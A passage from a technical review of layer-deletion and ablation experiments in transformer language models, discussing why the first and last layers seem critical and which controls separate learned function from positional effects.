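If the last layer does lower the scores of wrong tokens, deleting it can raise perplexity a lot without changing the top prediction. Suppose that four tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", and that the last layer lowers the scores of three of them by 3. The example ignores normalisation.

| Token | Score with the last layer | Probability | Score without it | Probability |
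|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mat" | 5 | 94.8% | 5 | 47.5% |
| "floor" | 1 | 1.7% | 4 | 17.5% |
| "sofa" | 1 | 1.7% | 4 | 17.5% |
| "roof" | 1 | 1.7% | 4 | 17.5% |

The model predicts "mat" either way, so a test that counts only top predictions shows no damage. But if "mat" is the true next token, the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.74, and the perplexity for that token doubles from 1.05 to 2.10.

If the true token is "floor", deleting the layer lowers the loss from 4.05 to 1.74. In this example, the last layer lowers the average loss only if "mat" is right more than 77% of the time. Sharpening helps when high confidence is justified, so deleting a layer that sharpens predictions could raise the loss on predictable text and lower it on text that is hard to predict.

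In OLMoE-1B-7B, removing parts of the last layer raised the loss much more than removing similar parts of five other layers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each layer's MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the most heavily weighted experts from one layer at a time, on 500 tokens of Wikipedia text. Removing the top three raised the average loss by 0.214 in layer 15, the last of 16, and by at most 0.061 in the other layers tested.

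Removing seven experts raised a token's loss by a median of less than 0.02 in every layer tested, including the last. But at the 95th percentile, the increase was 2.63 in the last layer and at most 0.71 in the others. This means that for one token in twenty, removing the last layer's experts cut the probability of the true next token by a factor of about 14 or more.

Layer 0 was among the least sensitive layers in this experiment. Removing its top three experts raised the loss by only 0.016. This is an exception to the usual pattern, but the experiment left the layer's attention and other experts in place, so it removed much less than a full deletion would.

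### When keeping the last layer does more harm

Tyukin and colleagues also tested whether keeping the last layer helps when deleting layers near the end. They removed about 10%, 25% or 33% of the layers from Llama-2 without healing, either from the very end or from just before the last layer. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Share of layers left | Last layer deleted | Last layer kept |
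|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | – | 46.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 46.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 75% | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 66% | 40.3% | 40.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 100% | – | 55.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 90% | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 75% | 53.2% | 25.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 51.8% | 19.1% |

In the 13B model, deleting the last layer's neighbours but keeping the last layer itself reduced MMLU accuracy to about the level of guessing, whereas deleting them all reduced it very little. Gromov and colleagues' rule of always keeping the last layer had failed in much the same way on Llama-2-70B until they healed the model.

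Tyukin and colleagues suggest that the last layer's MLP works poorly when earlier deletions have altered the stream it reads. A large update based on the wrong input could do more harm than no update. When they removed only attention parts and kept the last layer intact, the 13B model still scored 54.5% with 90% of its attention parts remaining, so the last layer's poor performance seems to come from the missing MLPs.

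GPT-2 Medium may have a similar weakness, since Basu and colleagues found that its last layer multiplied the relative length of a small error by about 1.4. This measurement shows how the layer responds to a faulty input, but not what the model would lose without the layer.

The 13B model with 90% of its layers gave the opposite result on HellaSwag, scoring 78.1% with the last layer and 71.3% without it. A disagreement between the tests would fit the idea that the last layer adjusts probabilities, which affect HellaSwag and MMLU differently. However, the published HellaSwag scores with the last layer kept are identical to the decimal whether whole layers or only MLPs were removed. The same is true of two other benchmarks, so at least one set of scores was probably copied by mistake. The MMLU scores do differ between the two experiments.

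### GPT-2, Pythia and newer models

GPT-2's predictions largely stayed the same when Lad and colleagues swapped its last two layers, while some other models failed. To look for a reason, they swapped layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B and compared each attention component's output before and after. In the second half of GPT-2 XL, attention heads produced much the same output in their new position, and it was similar to that of the heads they replaced. In Pythia, the heads' outputs changed more with their position. If neighbouring heads are nearly interchangeable in GPT-2, swapping them should do little harm.

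Lad and colleagues suggest two possible reasons the models differ. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which may have encouraged redundancy. GPT-2 XL also spreads a similar number of parameters over 48 layers instead of 24, so each layer is smaller and may change the prediction more gradually.

They didn't test either idea, and they say they don't isolate the causes of differences between models. Comparing GPT-2 Medium with Pythia-410M, which is similar in size, would hold depth constant because both have 24 layers. But the two families also differ in training data, in whether they tie their embeddings, and in whether attention and the MLP run in parallel.

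GPT-2's last layer matters even though the model tolerates a swap. Basu and colleagues compressed one layer of GPT-2 Small at a time, so severely that little of it remained. Compressing the last layer, layer 11, raised perplexity from 23 to about 60, compared with 26 to 29 for any one of layers 6 to 10 and 1.5 million for layer 0. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh replaced MLPs with linear maps, and replacing the last one did the most damage.

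*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports a stronger result for GPT-2 Medium, but it is hard to interpret. Garcia replaced each layer's weights with those of every other layer in turn and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. The paper describes the first and last layers as highly specialised because every replacement involving either one gave a divergence above 2.0. But it also reports that 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs stayed below 0.10, with layers 0 and 1 as the only exception. Layer 23 is the last layer and layer 22 is its neighbour, so the two statements can't both be correct, and the experiment doesn't settle whether the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has a close substitute.

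Newer models also differ widely. Basu and colleagues removed four layers from the end of each of three models, without healing, and compared the results with those from removing four better-chosen layers.

| Model | Intact perplexity | Best choice of four tested | Four from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.5 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3 | 8.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13.5 | 33.4 | 2,467 |

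Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers, so depth can't explain the contrast between them. As with the two-layer removal described earlier, it is unclear whether the four removed layers included the last one. In Mistral, the best layers to remove were also deep, probably from layers 23 to 27, so the harm comes from removing layers close to the end, not deep layers in general.

Deleting Mistral's last four layers worsened its accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks much less than its perplexity. Accuracy averaged 65.8%, compared with 72.1% for the best choice of layers to delete.

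### Training a model to do without its last layer

If the last layer matters because of what it has learned, changing the training should change how much it matters. Two existing methods could test this. Early-exit training teaches a model to predict the next token from the stream at several depths, so that it can stop early on easy text. In a simple version, the training loss is

loss = Σ a_l × (next-token loss of U · LN(x(l)))

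where the weights a_l determine how much each depth counts. An ordinary model has a positive weight only at the end, so nothing in its training directly requires the unembedding to work on the stream before the last layer. Early-exit training does require this, and so it should make the last layer less costly to delete.

The other method, layer dropout, skips layers at random during training. If it sometimes skips the last layer, the unembedding has to work with the output of the second-to-last layer, so some of the sharpening must happen earlier. Tyukin and colleagues cite work on both methods, including structured dropout by Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) and LayerSkip by Elhoushi and colleagues (2024), but their experiments use only ordinary Llama-2 models.

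GPT-2's dropout is weaker evidence because it switches off individual activations rather than whole layers. A model also doesn't need to be trained with dropout to tolerate the removal of its last layer, since deleting that layer from Pythia 6.9B barely increases its loss.

*Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* takes a third approach and penalises the jump during pretraining. Deleting the last layer from a model trained this way, and from an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty, would test whether deletion does so much damage because the layer's update is large. If the damage were the same despite the smaller jump, the layer's importance would have to come from the content of its update rather than its size.

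## Which controls separate learned function from position?

Several controls can help estimate the position effect in a deletion result, which is the harm that losing any layer in that place would cause, whatever the layer had learned. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, speech recognisers and small parts of GPT-2. Nobody seems to have applied all of the controls to the layers of one language model.

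### What replaces the missing output

Every ablation replaces a component's original output, and the replacement can itself cause errors. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of the replacement. It removes information about the current input, and it can also give later components false information, which they call spoofing. Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component. If the component's information is removed, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of 0.69. If the component instead outputs what it would for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

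Layer deletion uses zero as the replacement, a value that later layers may never have met in training. Suppose that a component writes 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the other half, so that only the difference carries information. With μ for the mean output and V for its variance, the errors are:

| Replacement | Average squared error | General formula |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | V + μ² |
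| Output on a randomly chosen input | 2 | 2V |
| Mean output | 1 | V |

A component can therefore seem vital under zero ablation just because later layers rely on a constant that it always adds.

Li and Janson propose a replacement that they call optimal ablation. They search for the constant a* that keeps the altered model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average KL divergence when a replaces the output

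The constant replacement starts as the mean output, and gradient descent then adjusts it to reduce the harm. In principle, no replacement that ignores the input can do less harm than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average harm can't be lower than the best constant's. Any extra harm from another method that ignores the input must therefore be spoofing.

They tested this on the names task in GPT-2 Small, ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately.

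| Replacement | Average KL divergence | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this one (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Output on another prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean output | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Output on the same prompt with other names | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, about 89% of the effect of zeroing came from substituting zero for the component's output, rather than from losing the information it carried. This figure pools components from all depths, so it doesn't show whether layer 0 would still have the largest effect under optimal ablation.

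Zeroing might be especially misleading at layer 0. In GPT-2 Small, zeroing layer 0's output leaves the residual stream at about one eleventh of its usual length, and normalisation then scales up the embedding to make up the difference. If replacing the output with an optimal constant reduced the damage to that of a middle layer, the severe damage would be mostly a side effect of zeroing. The evidence on MLP0 suggests otherwise, at least for names. When Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average instead of zero, the model still came to prefer the wrong name.

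Optimal ablation doesn't remove the position effect, because information that goes missing at layer 0 is still missing for every later layer.

A norm-matched replacement controls for length instead. It substitutes a random vector r that is as long as the original output f:

r = ‖f‖ · z / ‖z‖, where z is a vector of random numbers

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) applies this procedure to the whole residual stream at the second mention of a name. It uses a new random direction for every prompt and layer, so the replacement can't introduce another name.

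Researchers could use the same idea to get a baseline for position by leaving every layer intact and adding a random vector after one layer at a time, with its norm always set to, say, 30% of the residual stream's. If the damage fell as sharply after layer 0 as it does in deletion experiments, position would be a good explanation for that fall. If the damage were similar at every depth, the sharp fall would have to come from what the layers write. But random vectors are also unfamiliar inputs, and how well later layers tolerate them depends on training.

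*Copying Before Suppression* reports a related test in which depth had little effect over most of the model. In a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters, the researchers replaced the stream at the second mention with the stream from a matched prompt, three layers at a time. The logit difference rose by 0.447 in layers 0 to 2, 0.388 in layers 3 to 5, 0.443 in layers 6 to 8 and 0.133 in layers 9 to 11. The model was early in training, and grouping the first three layers could hide an effect specific to layer 0.

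### Random weights in a trained layer

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer kept each layer in place but removed what it had learned. In re-initialisation, they reset one layer's weights to their values before training. In re-randomisation, they drew new weights for the layer from the initialisation distribution. The other layers kept their trained weights, and the network got no further training.

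If deleting a layer harms performance but re-initialising it does not, the network depends on having something in that position, but not on what the layer learned. If re-initialising also harms performance, the learned weights may matter, or the random output may be doing damage.

Zhang and colleagues first tested a simple network for recognising handwritten digits, which had three layers of 256 units and a final classifier. Replacing any trained layer's weights with new random values (re-randomising) reduced accuracy to chance. Restoring the random values the layer had before training (re-initialising) did serious harm only in the first layer. Both sets of values came from the same distribution, but the rest of the network had trained alongside the original ones. A layer that can be re-initialised without serious harm can therefore still be necessary, because other layers have learned to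 use its initial random weights.

The first layer might be sensitive because training updated it more strongly than the others. Sensitivity should then change gradually with depth, but it differed sharply between the first layer and those after it. A layer's sensitivity was also not clearly related to how far its weights moved during training.

In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread through the network instead of clustering at the start. Most other blocks tolerated both kinds of reset. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the skip connection carries most of the signal. They also trained new networks with these blocks either frozen at random values or left out. The table gives error rates in percent. The re-initialisation figures are averages over blocks reset one at a time.

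| Network | Dataset | Intact | One block re-initialised | Trained with blocks frozen | Trained without the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Random blocks were worse than no blocks in ResNet-50, even though the other layers could adapt to them during training, but much better than no blocks in ResNet-152 on ImageNet. The effects of resetting individual blocks also don't predict the effect of resetting several at once. Resetting all the robust blocks together harmed the deeper networks, though a well-chosen half of them could be reset together.

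Without any adaptation, random output will often do more harm than no output. Deleting a layer changes the stream by −f. Giving it random weights changes the stream by r − f, and

‖r − f‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖f‖² − 2 r·f

In a space with many dimensions, r and f are nearly perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero. If r is as long as f, the error is about 1.4 times as long as under deletion. If r is ten times as long as f, the error is about ten times as long. In a transformer whose initial weights are small, a re-initialised layer may instead write almost nothing, which makes the test nearly the same as deletion. Re-initialisation results should therefore include the length of the layer's output.

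### The same test on speech and images

In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on Conformers, speech recognisers that combine attention with convolution. They trained models with 10, 31 and 119 million parameters, five times each. In the largest, re-randomising several of the 17 layers had little effect on the error rate, and the results for those layers varied little between runs. The smaller models had fewer such layers.

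In a Conformer, the later layers were more likely to be critical, unlike in most language models. Like those models, a Conformer has skip connections and many layers downstream of its early ones, so neither feature is enough to make the early layers the most sensitive to a reset.

Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, came closer to isolating learned function by comparing fifty image classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and training images but differed in training method. They re-randomised one layer at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

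In this design, every layer has the same position in all fifty models, so systematic differences between them must come from training. The differences were large. One convolution in the third stage averaged 36% across the models but reached 95% in one trained with PixMix, a way of altering the training images. Every layer was important in at least one model. Some results are noisy, with standard errors of up to 45% for a few layers.

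Some layers were critical in all fifty models, including the first convolution, the final classifier and the downsampling convolution in the first stage. Skip connections can explain why these three matter without a position effect. The first convolution and the classifier have no skip connection around them, so resetting either one scrambles the only route from image to answer. The downsampling convolution is part of a skip connection, so resetting it scrambles the signal that would otherwise bypass the block. In a transformer, the embedding and unembedding correspond to the first convolution and the classifier. Layer 0 and the last layer have skip connections around them, so these results are less informative about them.

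### Random and averaged weights in language models

No published study seems to re-initialise each whole layer of a language model in turn. In *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026) sorted the weights of a single weight matrix into 32 clusters and gave all the weights in a cluster one shared value, which did little harm. They then randomised the 32 values but kept each weight in its cluster.

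The next table gives perplexities after they did this to one MLP matrix in layer 10.

| Shared values | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-135M |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.08 | 27.52 |
| Random, in the original order | 9.17 | 28.35 |
| Random, in random order | 9.76 | 43.92 |
| Original values, shuffled | 20.67 | 3,151 |

The model tolerates random values well if large weights stay large and small ones stay small. The shuffle did the most damage, but it also made the weights' variance more than five times as large, so the loss of order is only part of the reason. In another test on Llama, Aizpurua and colleagues kept the order but stretched the values until the variance was 55 times as large, and perplexity rose to 1,160. When they rescaled the same values to the original mean and variance, perplexity was 9.09. When an experiment puts random weights in a layer, the damage can therefore come mostly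 from the size of those weights.

Early layers were more sensitive even when the order stayed the same. Aizpurua and colleagues attribute this to a constant offset in the layer's output that normalisation doesn't remove and the residual stream only partly dilutes. If so, some of the sensitivity comes from the residual stream's small norm in early layers. The experiment disrupts a layer much less than re-initialising it would, because the clusters preserve much of the learned pattern.

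Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced each layer of the 30-layer SmolLM2-135M with the average of its two neighbours. The original model's perplexity, measured on only ten sentences, was 22.6. It rose by 63,419% when layer 11 was replaced and by 2,737% for layer 1, but fell by 0.6% for layer 17. The first and last layers each have only one neighbour, so the method can't apply to them. Wietrzykowski lists their change as 0.0% and calls them redundant, but the zeros probably mean that they weren't tested.

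A second experiment in the same study supports this reading. Wietrzykowski added noise to the weights of one layer at a time. The noise had half the standard deviation of the weights.

| Layer | Perplexity with noise | Multiple of the intact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 54.7 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 4,323 | 191 |
| 17 | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| 29 (last) | 1,289 | 57 |

Layer 29 is far from redundant, and layer 0 is much less fragile than layer 11. Position alone would not explain why fragility peaks at layer 11. However, noise leaves much of a layer's function intact, so a layer could tolerate noise and still be essential.

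### Random parts of the same layer

For a head or a group of neurons, the simplest control is to ablate randomly chosen parts of the same size in the same layer. If this does as much harm as ablating the original part, that part's apparent importance comes from its layer.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, used this control in GPT-2 when they looked for the neurons that compute whether a noun is singular or plural. Their method learns a mask that switches neurons on or off while the model's weights stay fixed. It favours masks that keep few neurons on and make their combined output point in one direction for singular nouns and another for plural ones.

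The researchers tested the neurons they found on sentences such as "the farmer near the parents", where the next verb has to agree with "farmer". They fitted the mask at "parents" but tested whether the model preferred "is" to "are". If the neurons extract number from nouns in general, ablating them should also stop the model from identifying "farmer" as singular.

Ablating the neurons in MLP0 of GPT-2 Small, or those in the layer 1 MLP of GPT-2 Medium, reduced agreement nearly to chance. Ablating random groups of the same size from the same MLP did little harm. So a group of neurons isn't essential for this task just because it is in an early MLP. The result also fits the idea that GPT-2's first MLP re-encodes the token, since grammatical number is a property of the word itself.

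The control has two weaknesses. Lepori and colleagues drew the random groups from neurons outside the circuit, so a random group was less likely to contain useful ones. Groups with the same number of neurons can also write vectors of very different lengths, so a stricter baseline would match the length of the removed output as well. Even with a perfect match, the comparison would cover only a small part of the layer, while deletion removes all of it.

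An effect can be many times larger than the random baseline and still be small. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removes a single direction from the activations of fine-tuned models and compares the result with removing random directions at the same layer. The chosen direction comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the activations. In Pythia-160M, on a bracket-matching task, removing the probe's direction at layer 7 reduced the accuracy above chance by 30%, 83 times as much as removing a random direction. On a task about odd and even counts, the ratio at layer 11 was 60, but the reduction was only 3.6%, with an uncertainty of 6.4 points. A random direction among hundreds usually carries very little of the activations' variation, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

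### Training without the part

Another control is to train a model without a given part from the start. If other layers learn to do the same work, deleting the part from an ordinary model is so damaging because training happened to put that work there. If the model performs badly however long it trains, the architecture may need that part in that position.

In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models in which every layer had attention but only some had an MLP. They placed the layers with MLPs at the start, in the middle or at the end, and enlarged those MLPs to keep the total parameter count the same.

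The table compares models in which 70% of the layers had an MLP. The figures are improvements over an ordinary model, averaged across six measures for the smaller models and eight for the largest. For three models, the published ranking gives only an upper limit.

| Model | MLPs in the first 70% | MLPs in the middle 70% | MLPs in the last 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285M, 12 layers | at most +1.37% | +3.78% | +1.94% |
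| 570M, 24 layers | at most +0.12% | +1.81% | +0.12% |
| 570M, 40 layers | +2.35% | +3.36% | at most +2.15% |
| 1.2B, 40 layers | +0.69% | +1.29% | +0.52% |

The middle arrangement was best at all four sizes. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, it left the first six and last six layers without an MLP. In the 12-layer model, the best arrangement of all had MLPs in only the last 90% of layers, leaving layers 0 and 1 without one, and beat the ordinary model by 4.72%. The 40-layer model with 570 million parameters is a partial exception because its best arrangement had MLPs in the first 90% of layers.

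Deleting MLPs after training gives nearly the opposite ranking. In GPT-2 Small, MLP0 is vital, while most middle MLPs are dispensable when deleted one at a time. The two results are compatible because a model can learn to do without an early MLP, but a model that has learned to rely on one performs badly without it. This is good evidence that the first MLP becomes important through training, not simply because of its position.

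Ikeda and colleagues also calculated an importance score for each layer by dividing each model's loss of performance equally among its layers without an MLP. The score was highest in the middle, but it is less convincing than the direct comparison. A central layer lacks an MLP only in models where at most half of the layers have one, and those models tended to do worse in general. Some of the loss attributed to central layers may therefore be due to a shortage of MLPs. The enlarged MLPs also complicate the results, because a benefit could come from larger MLPs in the middle rather than from the lack of MLPs at the ends.

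Researchers could run a sharper test by deleting each layer in turn from the 12-layer model that has no MLP in layers 0 and 1. If deleting layer 0 still did the most damage, its position or its attention would be responsible. If deleting layer 2, which has the first MLP, did the most damage instead, the vulnerability would be tied to the first MLP's function rather than to layer 0's position.

### Untrained networks and training checkpoints

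Before training, all layers of the same kind get their weights from the same distributions, so no layer has a learned role. A deletion sweep on an untrained transformer would therefore show what position contributes on its own. There seems to be no published sweep of this kind.

Next-token loss would be a poor measure of the effect of deleting layers from an untrained model, because the model predicts at about chance before the deletion and probably will afterward too. The change in the final residual stream, or the KL divergence between the predictions before and after deletion, would be more informative. If layer 0 stood out on these measures, the cause would be the architecture and the initial weights. However, the result could depend on arbitrary choices, such as the scale of the initial embeddings. If their norms are small, layer 0 can change the stream's direction a lot without having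 learned anything, so the sweep would need to cover several initial scales.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze all the layers at their random starting values and trained only the unembedding and the embedding, including its position vectors. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these networks scored 100% on modular addition, ten-digit addition, balancing parentheses and recalling a value from earlier in the input. At a width of 16, their accuracy on modular addition was 1.3%, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained network of that width.

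Zhong and Andreas explain that a wide random network already contains many computations, and that training the embedding steers the inputs into a small subspace where the network happens to do the right one. In their experiments, training only the unembedding gave 27.3% accuracy on ten-digit addition. Training only the embedding gave 100% on that task but 1.2% on modular addition.

Random layers were much worse than trained ones at storing facts. In a test with arbitrary pairs of numbers and answers, a fully trained two-layer network memorised 80.5% of the examples, compared with 4.5% for one with random layers. If a first MLP acts as a store of facts about individual tokens, it probably depends on training in a way that simple arithmetic does not.

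These partly trained networks perform well enough for deleting a layer to make them measurably worse, so a deletion sweep on them would avoid the problem with untrained networks. They would need more than two layers to show a pattern with depth. If deleting layer 0 did the most harm, learned specialisation inside the layers could not explain it. But the result would still reflect some learning, because the embedding has adapted to those layers' particular weights. Repeating the test with many random seeds would show whether the pattern depends on layer position.

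Running a full deletion sweep at several training checkpoints would show when the pattern appears. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) compares Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000, and most of the changes it tracks in the models' internal features happen in the first 10,000 steps. It ablates features in four layers of each model, but not in layer 0. A full sweep could use the same checkpoints and add more early in training.

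The nearest existing result comes from speech models. Zhou and colleagues re-randomised layers of Conformers at several points in training. They found that the layers that tolerated this were at first spread through the model, and that the division between critical and tolerant layers became distinct only later.

A similar result in a language model would count against a purely positional explanation, but it would not rule out every effect of position, because the norm of the residual stream changes during training and alters how much each layer's position matters. Early checkpoints also have less performance to lose, so the ratio of the damage from deleting layer 0 to the median damage across layers would be a fairer comparison than the raw increase in loss.

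### A lookup table in place of MLP0

If MLP0 acts as an extension of the embedding, a table with one vector per token should be able to replace it. In Pythia such a table would be exact, but in GPT-2 MLP0's output also depends on position and context. No one seems to have published a test of how well a table would work in GPT-2.

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so a table with a row for every combination would need about 51 million rows. A practical test would use one row per token, filled with MLP0's average output for that token over a large sample of text. The rows could instead hold the effective embedding of McDougall and colleagues, which leaves out attention.

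The experiment would compare the loss under five conditions:

1. MLP0 intact.
2. Its average output over all tokens.
3. The correct row of the table for each token.
4. The same table with its rows shuffled, so that each token gets another token's vector.
5. A table that gives each token its own random vector, as long as the correct one.

The share of MLP0's contribution that the table restores is

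(loss with the average − loss with the table) / (loss with the average − intact loss)

Suppose the intact loss is 3.0 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the average output gives 8.0, and the correct table gives 3.5. The correct table then removes 4.5 of the 5 nats of added loss, or 90%, and the remaining 10% reflects context, position and errors in the table. If the shuffled table gives 9.0, MLP0 matters because it gives each token the right vector, rather than because later layers just need some vector of the usual kind. If the random table does much better than the shuffled one, vectors that belong to other tokens do more harm than meaningless vectors.

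Averaging can make the table look worse than it should. If a token's output has a fixed part of length 8 and a perpendicular part of length 6 that varies with context, its usual length is 10 but its average has length 8. The researchers would have to scale the average back up to the usual length and test the table on text they had not used to build it. The averages for rare tokens would still be unreliable because they come from few examples.

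A successful table would show what MLP0 does, but not how much of the damage from deleting layer 0 is due to its position. Building a similar table for each later MLP would help. If the tables restored 90% of MLP0's contribution but only 10% of MLP5's, the embedding role would be specific to MLP0.

### Putting the controls together

No single control is decisive, and they fail in different ways. The table excludes comparisons between architectures because these change the learned function as well as the design. One such comparison is Abbes and colleagues' finding that layer 0 accounts for a smaller share of the damage in Mamba models.

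| Control | What stays fixed | Result that favours learned function | Result that counts against it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant | Layer and place | Layer 0 still does far more harm than others | Damage falls to that of a middle layer | Lost information still affects all later layers |
| Random vector of matched length | Size of the disturbance | Similar damage at every depth | Damage drops sharply after layer 0 | Random vectors are unfamiliar inputs |
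| Re-initialisation | Layer stays in place | Reset does great harm | Deletion does harm, reset does not | Random output can be too long or too short |
| Same architecture, different training | Every layer's place | Critical layers change | The same layers are always critical | Some layers have no skip connection |
| Random parts of the same layer | Place and number of neurons | Chosen part does much more harm | Random parts do equal harm | Parts may differ in output length |
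| Training without the part | Total parameters | Other layers take over its work | No model does well without it | Other parts become larger |
| Untrained or partly trained network | Architecture | Layer 0 stands out only after training | Layer 0 stands out from the start | Initial scale affects the result |
| Lookup table for MLP0 | Typical outputs | Correct table works, shuffled one fails | Shuffled table works as well | Averages lose length and context |

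Suppose ablating one attention head in layer 0 raises the loss by 2.0 nats, while ablating equally large random parts of layer 0 raises it by 1.7 on average. In GPT-2 Small, a head produces 64 numbers, so a random part could be 64 of the 768 numbers that the layer's twelve heads produce.

Removing the head multiplies perplexity by 7.4, while the baseline, removing a random part of the same size from layer 0, multiplies it by 5.5. So 85% of the increase in loss would be expected from removing any part of that size from layer 0. Only the remaining 0.3 nats, a factor of 1.35 in perplexity, are evidence that this head is special.

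The strength of that evidence depends on how much the damage from ablating random parts varies. If that damage is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, ablating about one random part in fifteen would do at least as much damage as ablating the head. If the standard deviation is 0.05, almost none would. Later layers can also counteract an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues found, so the head may contribute more than the damage suggests.

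The 1.7 nats also include effects other than position. The random parts come from a trained layer, so removing them also removes some of what that layer learned. Removing them may also do so much damage because of the value that replaces them. Suppose the researchers repeat the test with optimal constants, and the damage falls to 0.5 nats for the head and 0.1 for the random parts. In that case, most of the original damage came from the replacement, and the head matters five times as much as a typical part of its layer. If the damage falls to 0.12 and 0.10 instead, there is little reason to think the head is special.
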